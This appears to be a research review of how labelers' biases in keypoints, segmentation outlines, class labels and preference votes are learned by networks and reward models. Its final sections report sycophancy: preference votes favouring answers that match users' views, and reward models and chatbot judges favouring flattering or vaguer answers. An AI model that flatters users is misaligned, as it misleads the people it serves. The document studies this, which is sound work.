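The average size of an error is a poor measure of a shift, so these figures do not show that the labelers' biases are negligible. Suppose four predictions each miss by 1.35 pixels, one to the right, one to the left, one upward and one downward. Their average error is 1.35 pixels, but their average error vector is zero because opposite misses cancel. If all four move half a pixel to the left, the misses become 0.85, 1.85, 1.44 and 1.44 pixels. The average error rises by less than 0.05 pixels, because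 the shift makes one miss smaller and another larger, but the average error vector is now half a pixel long and points left. A gap as small as the one between 1.35 and 1.44 pixels could therefore come from a shift of about half a pixel.

The average vector is also easy to estimate, because the two test images contain 864 marked balls. If random misses of about one pixel in each direction were independent, averaging over that many balls would reduce them to roughly 0.04 pixels. The shift would not show up in the usual detection scores, since Puthalath and colleagues count a ball as found when the prediction is within 20 pixels of the reference. By that standard, their final model found 97.5% of the balls.

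Whether a shift matters depends on the measurement. A ball's velocity comes from the difference between its positions in successive frames, so a constant shift cancels out, leaving random error as the main problem. But a ball's measured distance from the container wall includes the whole shift.

The evidence that the networks learned their labelers' shifts is direct but limited. The two labelers marked different images, so the networks were trained on different images as well as different labelers' marks. The difference in images alone would not explain why each network's shift matched its own labeler's, but two networks are a small sample. If their shifts had pointed in random directions, both would have matched their labelers' shifts to within a quadrant one time in sixteen.

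Another weakness is that Puthalath and colleagues had no independent measurement of where the balls were, so they could compare labelers only with one another. As with the votes that Ferrara and colleagues analysed, such comparisons show how people's biases differ but not the bias that everyone shares. If uneven lighting led everyone to draw circles too far toward the bright side of each ball, the mean positions used as the reference would contain that error, and a network that copied it would look accurate. Detecting the error would require images in which the balls' positions are known, such as computer-generated ones.

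### Combining marks from many people

Averaging marks requires knowing which ones refer to the same point. That is fairly easy for balls 38 pixels wide, but much harder when annotators choose what to mark. For *KeypointNet*, You, Lou and colleagues (2020) asked people to mark up to 24 important points on three-dimensional models of everyday objects. Between 5 and 26 people worked on each category, and the final dataset has 103,450 points on 8,234 models.

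To combine annotators' marks on 3D models, Yang You and colleagues trained a network to give every point on a surface an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for corresponding points on different models. Grouping the marks by distance would have failed on details such as an aeroplane's tail, which has four important points close together. They then chose the points whose embeddings had the smallest total distance to those of the annotators' marks, which made the result less sensitive to stray marks than an average of positions would be. Experts checked the chosen points, partly by whether they matched the object's symmetry.

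The method assumes that marks scatter around the true point in a bell curve, because many small mistakes add up. Adding up small mistakes accounts for the curve's shape, but the curve can still be centred in the wrong place. The symmetry check might catch some shared errors, such as everyone marking both wing tips of an aeroplane too far to the left, because the two points would no longer mirror each other. It would miss an error that keeps the points symmetrical, such as everyone marking both tips too far outward.

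Combining annotators' labels reduces a bias more effectively when only a minority of them share it. *Full segmentation annotations of 3D time-lapse microscopy images of MDA231 cells* (2025) describes three annotators who outlined cells, one of whom drew larger outlines than the others. A majority vote on each pixel matched the reference outlines much better than a single annotator's outlines did, although the reference covered only 30 image slices.

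### Spread along a contour

Facial landmarks include the corners of the eyes and a series of points along the jaw. An eye corner is distinct in every direction. On a smooth jaw, annotators can see the edge of the face, but they have few cues for how far along it each point belongs.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ADNet*, found that annotators' marks and an ordinary landmark network's errors both varied more along a facial contour than across it. They used 300W, a dataset of face photographs with 68 landmarks each, whose creators had measured how much annotators disagreed. The network's errors averaged 2.55% of the distance between the outer eye corners when measured along the contour, and 1.91% when measured across it.

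Huang and colleagues call this pattern "error-bias", but it is a difference in spread, not a directional shift. An annotator who places jaw points too high on one face and too low on the next has a wide spread but may have no shift, whereas one who places them too low on every face has a shift. The averages of 2.55% and 1.91% can't distinguish these cases because misses in either direction count as positive. An average error vector for each landmark could distinguish them.

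The similar shape also does not show that the network learned its errors from the annotators. A smooth jaw gives both networks and people few clues about position along the contour. Annotators also placed the test landmarks, so even a network that placed every point perfectly would appear to make larger errors along the contour.

Huang and colleagues used the pattern to improve training. Their loss gives squared errors across the contour twice the weight of errors along it, because they reasoned that labels are less reliable along the contour. Combined with a component that focuses the network on the area around each point and its contour, the loss reduced errors to 2.28% along the contour and 1.54% across it. When they tested the loss alone, giving more weight to errors along the contour made overall accuracy slightly worse than equal weights did.

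They also noticed some inaccurate chin landmarks in the harder photographs and traced them to misplaced boxes around the faces. If such boxes tend to be misplaced in the same direction, they would cause a true shift.

### Annotators' styles in medical images

In image segmentation, annotators outline a region, such as a tumour, and a network learns to predict which pixels are inside. An annotator who always draws outlines too large moves the whole edge outward, much as a labeler with a constant shift moves every point in one direction. Researchers usually compare two outlines by their Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score ranges from 0 for regions with no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

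Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019), in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, trained two networks of the same kind, each on a different annotator's outlines of multiple sclerosis lesions in 21 brain scans. The first annotator had four years of experience doing this and the second had ten. Each network scored 0.82 against new outlines by the annotator it had learned from, but the two networks scored only 0.74 and 0.72 against the other annotator's outlines.

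The first annotator marked a smaller total lesion volume than the second in 15 of the 21 scans. The network trained on the first annotator's outlines gave the smaller volume in 20 of 21. Shwartzman and colleagues conclude that training amplified the bias, but some of the greater consistency could also come from averaging out random error. If one person's volumes are 10% smaller on average but the difference varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 18%, they will be smaller in about 71% of scans. Reducing the standard deviation to 6% raises the figure to 95%, with the same average bias.

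In a second comparison, an experienced radiologist outlined bleeding in 28 brain scans both by hand and with a semi-automatic program. The hand-drawn volumes were larger in 27 scans, and the network trained on them gave larger volumes in all 28 than the network trained on the semi-automatic outlines.

More recently, LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, tested the effect of adding random errors to outlines of the prostate. A urologist had outlined the prostate in 119 MRI scans. For the 72 training scans, the researchers made ten altered sets of outlines, with errors of 1 to 10 mm. The outline on each slice had an equal chance of growing by that set's error size, shrinking by it or staying the same. They trained one network on each altered set and one on the original outlines, then tested all eleven on 24 scans with unaltered outlines.

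| Planted error | Agreement between altered outlines (Dice) | Network's score (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| 5 mm | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 10 mm | 0.654 | 0.856 |

The networks did much better than one might expect from the quality of their labels, because these errors largely average out. The outline shrinks on a third of slices and grows on another third, so pixels just inside or just outside the true edge are still labelled correctly two thirds of the time. With unlimited data, a network that predicts the majority label for each pixel would recover the true edge whatever the size of the error. With 72 scans, the errors don't average out completely, so large ones still reduced accuracy.

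LaBella and colleagues conclude that errors of up to 5 mm may be tolerable, but this applies to random errors, not to a consistent style of drawing outlines. If a circle with a radius of 25 mm is drawn with a radius 5 mm too large, it has 44% too much area and a Dice score of 0.82 against the true circle. If every training outline had that error, a network that copied it would also score about 0.82 against the true outlines.

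The choice of reference can also change a network's score. Pandilova, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI*, scored one fixed set of predictions against outlines drawn on three types of MRI image and got 0.726, 0.685 and 0.673. The researchers attribute part of the difference to what each type of image makes visible, so not all of it is annotator error.

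Like an average distance, a Dice score hides the direction of an error. A region drawn 20% too large and one drawn 17% too small both score 0.91. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, therefore calculate

(pixels wrongly included − pixels wrongly left out) / pixels in either region,

which is positive when annotators draw too large and negative when they draw too small. They estimate the wrong pixels by comparing each label with the confident predictions of a network trained on other images. This avoids the need for true outlines, but if all the labels share an error, the network will probably learn it and the comparison will miss it.

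### The shift inside the network

None of these studies located a placement bias in a network's hidden layers. Puthalath and colleagues measured output positions, Huang and colleagues measured landmark errors, and Shwartzman and colleagues measured predicted outlines. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process with Explicit Modelling* (2026) notes that an annotator's bias is difficult to trace through a deep network's many nonlinear steps. Its method avoids the problem by adding each annotator's bias and variability as separate terms just before it computes the final probabilities.

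A network that outputs coordinates can shift them all by changing one number. The particle network can't, because its last layer computes each output pixel from 16 values at the same position, and adding a constant there would brighten the whole image without moving anything. To move a disc half a pixel to the left, training has to give more weight to features that are stronger on the disc's left side, or change earlier layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. A slight change to those layers could be enough, so finding such a change would not mean that the network had learned anything about the annotator.

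Researchers could test this by training only the last layer on one labeler's marks and checking whether the shift still appears. They could also take two networks that started from the same model but learned from labelers with opposite shifts, copy layers between them one at a time, and see which layers reverse the direction of the shift. Puthalath and colleagues have released their code, network weights and labeled images, which would make the first test fairly easy to run.

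Parikh and colleagues provide the closest evidence from hidden layers, though they studied outlines instead of points. In one experiment, they shrank the outlines on photographs of women's faces and left those on men's faces unchanged. In another, they gave images of darker skin more outlines from annotators who draw loosely. They report that such bias made the two groups easier to tell apart in the activations of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image before another part draws the outline.

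This result makes sense because the error depended on the group. But the encoder had been trained on other images before training on the biased outlines, and sex and skin tone are partly visible in the photographs. The biased outlines therefore seem more likely to have strengthened existing information than to have created a new feature for the annotators' error. A network could learn a constant shift, like those of the two labelers, without distinguishing groups.

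## Class labels and the people who gave them

Researchers can't measure the size or direction of a class label error in pixels, but many datasets record who gave each label, so researchers can train a model on some people's labels and test it on other people's. If the model does worse than it does on a random split, where the same people label both the training and the test examples, part of what it learned may be specific to its annotators. This test can't detect a bias that the new annotators share with the old ones, because the model's biased answers will match the new labels and its accuracy won't fall.

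### Testing on new annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran this test on three English datasets. MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs, and a model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are much smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly written by a few people. In every experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018.

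With the annotator's ID added to each input, model accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. An ID can help if annotators differ in some habit that predicts the answer, such as making the right option longer than the wrong ones.

Next, they removed the IDs and trained BERT to recognize each dataset's five most productive annotators from their examples. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a person's examples or attributes someone else's examples to that person. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but were below 0.5 on MNLI. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model recognized that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8.

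The third experiment tested BERT on examples from annotators who were absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five different held-out groups of five minor contributors was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, it was lower for some groups and higher for others.

Accuracy could also fall because some people write harder questions than others. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were only harder, training on a few more of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators, while on MNLI it barely changed. The researchers suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of contributors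 made the model less dependent on any one person.

These annotators wrote the examples as well as the answers, so the model could pick up their vocabulary, favorite topics and style. People who only label other people's text leave no writing style in it. The experiments therefore show that a model can depend on who made its data, but they don't isolate the effect of errors in judgment.

Researchers can isolate the effect of labeling by keeping the texts fixed and changing who labels them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an earlier study of this kind, which found significant differences in performance between models trained on labels from people who differed in first language, age or education. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), researchers fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect toxic text. The copy trained on labels from members of the relevant community consistently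 did better than the copies trained on outsiders' labels or on a majority vote of both groups. Such a ranking can depend on whose labels the test counts as correct, because a model's predictions tend to be closest to the labels of the people it learned from, as happened with the networks trained on two annotators' outlines of brain lesions.

### Stereotypes and hate speech

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) studied stereotypes as one possible cause of annotators' differences. They used a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes of a group by how warm and competent people think its members are.

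In their first study, 857 untrained American adults rated the competence and warmth of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on 8-point scales. They then labeled 56 social media posts about these groups as hate speech or not. For each extra point of competence they gave a group, participants applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about it. Warmth had no clear relationship with the number of hate labels. The researchers suggest that people may ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

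The second study used 27,665 posts labeled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers measured stereotypes in language rather than asking the annotators about their views. They calculated how close each group's name was to words for competence and warmth, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from which words occur together in Wikipedia. Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups whose names were closer to the competence words, and fewer of those posts were labeled as hate speech by majority vote.

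This second result is the opposite of the first study's. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that the 18 annotators had learned about the consequences of hate speech and were mostly young, educated and liberal. Hateful posts may also target stereotypically less competent groups more often. The first study used seven posts about each group, but the larger dataset was not balanced this way, so its labels could follow a stereotype and still be accurate.

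In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on random samples of these labels and tested them on the remaining posts. All three were more likely to flag harmless posts as hate speech when the posts mentioned groups with low warmth or competence scores. The BERT classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The classifiers showed no consistent pattern in the hate speech they missed. Two missed more when the posts mentioned groups with low competence scores, and the third missed less.

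All these links are correlational. Participants who rate a group as competent may differ from others in their politics or experience, and groups with different stereotypes also attract different amounts and kinds of abuse.

The third study has another weakness as evidence that classifiers learn annotators' bias. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from the annotators' majority vote, so a classifier that copied the annotators' bias perfectly would have made no errors. The classifiers therefore added the false alarms themselves. If most training posts that mention a group are labeled as hate, for example, a classifier may treat the group's name as a sign of hate. Stereotypes from pretraining can't fully explain the false alarms, because one of the three classifiers used only weighted word counts, without pretraining.

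### Separate parameters for each annotator

When annotators disagree about a text, a model that receives only the text has to predict the same label for all of them. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which four people rated the sentiment of a sentence about age discrimination as −1, 0, −2 and −2, on a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive). A text-only model predicted −1 for everyone, while a model with information about the annotators predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

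The model learns an embedding for each annotator during training. It multiplies this embedding by a weight that depends on both the annotator and the text, then adds the result to the text's representation at the input. A second type of embedding summarizes the labels that the annotator gave to other texts.

On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, using both embeddings raised BERT's accuracy at predicting individual people's labels from 47.1% to 64.6%. For emotion labels, an annotator embedding raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.0%. On tweets labeled for hate speech, the best gain was less than two percentage points.

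The gains disappeared when Deng and colleagues tested the model on new annotators. On the sentiment dataset, accuracy was 37.9% with both embeddings, compared with 43.9% with the text alone. On the other four datasets with many annotators, the embeddings made little difference or reduced accuracy slightly. The model learned each annotator's embedding from that person's labels, and it had no labels from the new annotators.

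A simpler method puts annotators' differences in the readout. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labeled for five moral themes. For each theme, such as care, a tweet could express the virtue, express the opposing vice or do neither. One version of their model calculates the scores for these three classes as

scores for annotator k = Wh + b + B_k,

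where h is the text's representation, W and b are the same for everyone, and B_k contains three numbers for annotator k. If B_k is 1 for vice and 0 for the other classes, that person's odds of choosing vice over either alternative are multiplied by about 2.7 on every tweet. The other version gives each annotator a separate readout from shared text features, so that a person can be stricter about some subjects than others.

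The average F1 across classes and themes, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 62.6 for ordinary BERT, 66.8 with the added constants and 72.8 with separate readouts. The larger gain from separate readouts suggests that people differ in which tweets they consider moral, as well as in how often they use each label. Some of that gain may come from the subject matter, though, because different clusters of annotators labeled different tweets, and a separate readout can adapt to a person's usual topics without learning anything about their judgment.

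The constants show how each annotator differs from the rest of the pool. When Ren and colleagues replaced them with a measure of how often each person used each label, the model did about as well. Training also pushes the average constant toward zero, so the method can't detect a bias that everyone shares. The per-annotator parameters used in preference training have the same limitation.

Modeling annotators separately can also make predictions worse. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that an ordinary hate speech classifier was 22 points less accurate on posts that annotators disagreed about than on posts they agreed about. Giving the classifier a separate output for each annotator widened the gap to 28 points.

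Embeddings can show which annotators label similarly, even without true labels, and researchers can then check whether those annotators have anything else in common. Deng and colleagues found that clusters of annotators in the sentiment data differed in their prevalent demographic traits. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), annotators' vectors separated noticeably by race and partly by income. However, that model builds the vectors from demographic traits, so some of the separation may come from the input rather than the labels.

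A model can also use demographic information just to identify individual annotators. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers gave language models each annotator's age, gender, race and education. This helped the models predict an annotator's labels a lot when no other annotator had the same combination, but hardly at all when many shared it. The models were using the combination as an ID, so the improvement was not evidence that members of a demographic group label alike.

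### Estimating error rates without true labels

Embeddings describe how people differ without showing who is right. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how often groups make each type of error, using Wikipedia comments with about ten labels each. Among comments labeled by both native and non-native English speakers, 16.9% of the native speakers' labels were "toxic", compared with 11.8% of the non-native speakers' labels. The gap alone doesn't show whether native speakers notice more insults or raise more false alarms.

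The GroupAnno model describes each annotator by two rates. Sensitivity is the chance of labeling a toxic comment as toxic, and specificity is the chance of labeling a harmless comment as harmless. The model sets the expected value of each rate to an overall average plus an adjustment for each of the annotator's demographic groups and another for the individual. The group adjustments help when an annotator has labeled too few comments to estimate their rates from those labels alone.

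Because the true labels are unknown, GroupAnno uses expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates. It begins with the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. It then adjusts the error rates and a text classifier to fit these estimates, and recalculates the probability that each comment is toxic:

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

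Here p is the classifier's probability that the comment is toxic, a is the probability of the annotators' labels if it is toxic, and b is the probability of those same labels if it is harmless. The two steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose p is 0.5 and two of three annotators call a comment toxic. Both have a sensitivity of 0.9 but a specificity of only 0.6, so they often flag harmless comments. The third annotator, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, calls the comment harmless. Then a is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and b is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144, so the probability that the comment is toxic is 36%, although a majority vote would have labeled it toxic.

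Liu and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets with 40 simulated annotators and known group error rates. It recovered every rate to within 0.06. It also inferred the right label for about 93% of items, compared with 72% and 75% for majority voting. An older method that estimates only individual error rates reached 91% and 92%, so the group information added only about one point.

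Expectation-maximization can sometimes detect an error rate that all annotators share, but only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators each miss 30% of toxic comments and never flag harmless ones. If their misses are independent, they will split on 63% of the toxic comments, and these split votes reveal the misses. But if all three miss the same 30%, perhaps because none of them recognizes a particular slur, every vote is unanimous and they appear to make no mistakes. GroupAnno assumes independence, so it would label the missed comments harmless and train its classifier to do the same.

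The method also assumes that each comment has one true label. If two groups reasonably set different thresholds for toxicity, the model will treat at least part of that difference as error.

### Traces in the hidden layers

Geva and colleagues concluded from their recognition experiment that the model captures information about annotators. But they had trained it to recognize annotators, so the experiment shows that the examples contain this information, not that a model trained to answer the questions represents it. Researchers could test whether such a model does by probing for the annotator's identity in a model trained only to answer the questions, and in the original BERT.

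If annotators only label texts and receive them at random, no one can tell from a model's hidden layers who labeled a new text. Training could still leave features in those layers that help predict how different groups would label it. Ren and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the annotator parameters and note that the encoder may contain information about annotators, but they did not test this.

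In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a classifier identified annotators almost perfectly from embeddings of their labels and written explanations, pooled over many examples. It still did so after the researchers removed everything in the embeddings that they could predict linearly from features such as length and punctuation. However, these embeddings encode what the annotators wrote and don't come from the hidden layers of a model trained on their labels. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a network with several specialized parts, which learned to capture variation within demographic groups. But the network receives annotators' demographics as input, so it doesn't have to learn them from the labels.

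*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that biased class labels change hidden layers. The researchers trained networks to classify breast tissue in X-ray images as dense or not dense. The images came from three manufacturers' scanners, and another network could distinguish the manufacturers perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, the researchers changed the labels from dense to not dense for 30% of patients in the lower of the two dense categories. For comparison, they did the same to a random third of the images.

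They then examined the activations in the layer just before the readout. In the networks trained on biased labels, the activations for dense tissue moved toward those for less dense tissue. When the bias affected Fujifilm, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the shift occurred mainly in Fujifilm images. When the bias affected a random third of the images, the shift spread to all of them, because nothing in an image showed whether it belonged to the affected third. The shift also spread to all manufacturers when the bias affected Hologic, which supplied 89% of the images.

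The table shows the share of truly dense images in the affected group that the network detected. The researchers chose the network's cutoff using separate validation images, whose labels were either correct or had the same bias.

| Group with biased labels | Correct training labels | Biased training, correct validation labels | Biased training, biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
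| Fujifilm | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| Hologic | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Correct validation labels repaired most of the damage for the random third and for Hologic, because a new cutoff could compensate for a shift that affected most images. They did not repair it for Fujifilm, because the scores of Fujifilm images had fallen while those of most other images had not, and no single cutoff could suit both groups.

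The network may not have learned a new feature for the bias. Stanley and colleagues looked only at the direction in the activations that best predicted tissue density. That direction probably tracks the network's final score closely, so the shift may just be the lower score showing up one layer earlier. They also did not test whether biased training made the manufacturers easier to distinguish in the activations.

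The groups in this experiment are scanners, not annotators, but the two groupings can coincide, for instance if one radiologist labels all the images from a hospital's only Fujifilm scanner.

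## Audits of real preference data and the reward models trained on it

In an existing preference dataset, researchers have to infer what annotators favored from the answers that won, whereas they know the strength of a bias they planted themselves. They can then test whether a reward model trained on those preferences reproduces, amplifies or reverses the annotators' bias.

### What annotators chose

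Early audits started from attributes the researchers already suspected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used regression on existing human votes to find which properties of an answer predicted a win. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win, which suggests that the votes contribute to sycophancy.

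A list of suspects can't turn up an attribute that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without one, using a sparse autoencoder for each. They converted every answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learned to rebuild each difference from an average of four features out of 32. A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what set the two answers apart. The researchers kept a description only if it also fitted other pairs. Finally, they fitted this equation to the votes for each feature:

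log-odds that answer A wins = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length.

Here β measures how much the feature matters when comparing answers of equal length. The embeddings came from a separate model, so the features describe the texts, not a reward model's hidden layers.

On average, the features predicted votes with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being judged. For randomly chosen inactive features, 33% matched.

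Some attributes that helped an answer in one dataset hurt it in another. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness votes, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. To compare other attributes, the researchers had a language model label 10,000 pairs per dataset. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and contested topics, disliked it more than any other attribute tested. Developers often merge such datasets, so some votes in the merged data contradict each other.

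A strong effect can also arise without annotator bias. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The annotators were probably right to mark these answers down, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even in answers to questions about it.

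Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so the researchers could estimate a separate β for each annotator. The average of these estimates reflects the pool's shared tilt, and their spread reflects individual differences. The spread was by far the largest for the preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

An audit can't detect a preference about something that never varies within a pair of answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and those differed more in subject matter. If an audit finds no preference between secular and traditional values, for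 example, the annotators may be indifferent, or the answers they compared may not have differed on those values.

### Whether a vote records a preference

These analyses treat every vote as evidence of what the annotator prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and later work showed that people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, where people also scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

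Researchers examined 44 cases in the PRISM data in which a person had scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real preference and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They selected the cases for inconsistency, so the counts describe the kinds of instability but not how common it is.

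PluriHarms gives a better idea of frequency. It contains three pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points within a pair. What this does to a training set depends on the direction of the differences:

| Pair of equivalent requests | People whose scores differed by over 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
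|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Third pair | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

On the first pair, people changed their scores in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. On the second, about as many people changed their scores by a large amount, but mostly in the same direction, which moved the average by 15 points. The changes on the first pair act as random error, while those on the second act as a shared bias toward one choice of words, which a model could learn.

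Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the variance of that person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if the scores were grouped at random. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, so removing the inconsistent ones would make the labels stricter as well as less noisy. Part of this link could be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores every request in a theme near 100 will look consistent.

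The paper's best-known figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. These labels come from scores for single prompts, not choices between two answers. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and used a cutoff of 50 to decide whether most of them considered a prompt harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The total of 28 would be 18.7% of 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of the labels. Some labels would also flip after removing half the annotators at random, because many votes are close. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether such filtering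 would improve a reward model.

They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strain at work shifts annotators' choices would locate some of it in working conditions. In their model, an annotator in state s, such as exhaustion, judges by a reward r_s, and a reward model fits an average over all the states in the data:

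P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r_s(A) − r_s(B)).

If annotators' states vary at random around a stable preference, they act as noise. But if one state is unusually common for months, averaging the labels does not remove its effect, even when annotators work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on this yet, and public datasets are poorly suited to testing it because they rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator had read beforehand.

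### What reward models score highly

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers used 100 questions per attribute and built a counterfactual pair of answers to each question.

They had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to add the attribute. Rewriting also changes other things, such as polish, so comparing the rewrite with the original would not have isolated the attribute. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to remove the attribute, and compared the two rewritten versions. Some other differences probably remained. In one of their examples, the long version of an answer about exercise adds a recommended number of minutes, so the versions differ in information as well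 as length.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the attributes, and the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because those questions were about research on language processing.

The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets. They gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also scored the vaguer version higher much more often than people chose it. They gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. On sycophancy, the models scored the flattering version higher slightly less often than people chose it. Three commercial chatbots of the time, used as judges,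 chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Models and people can disagree on many individual pairs even when their overall preference rates are similar. On sycophancy, for example, they chose the flattering version about equally often but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

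People also disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie, as participants could. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so votes on those attributes varied nearly as much as random guesses would. Even an ideal reward model would often disagree with such majorities. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, so the models' disagreement with people there is harder to attribute to noise in the votes.

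### Copied, enlarged or reversed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same attributes in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. When only one answer had a list-like structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They conclude that models may amplify small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% for structure doesn't by itself show that the reward model enlarged the annotators' preference, because a model that matched their votes exactly could produce it too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% share of votes corresponds to a reward advantage of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. In a counterfactual pair where nothing else differs, that advantage gives the structured answer the higher score every time, not just 65.5% of the time. Counting which answer scores higher therefore turns any consistent advantage, however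 small, into a rate near 100%. To show that a reward model has enlarged a preference, researchers would have to compare the gap in its scores with the log-odds of the votes.

The models favored jargon in 47.5% of cases, slightly below the 54.4% in the training data, but the majority of people in the experiment favored it in only 20.9%. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expertise, and annotators may have been rewarding the expertise. When GPT-4o adds jargon to a plain answer without improving anything else, people see only the drawback. A reward model trained on the ordinary answers can't distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for expertise.

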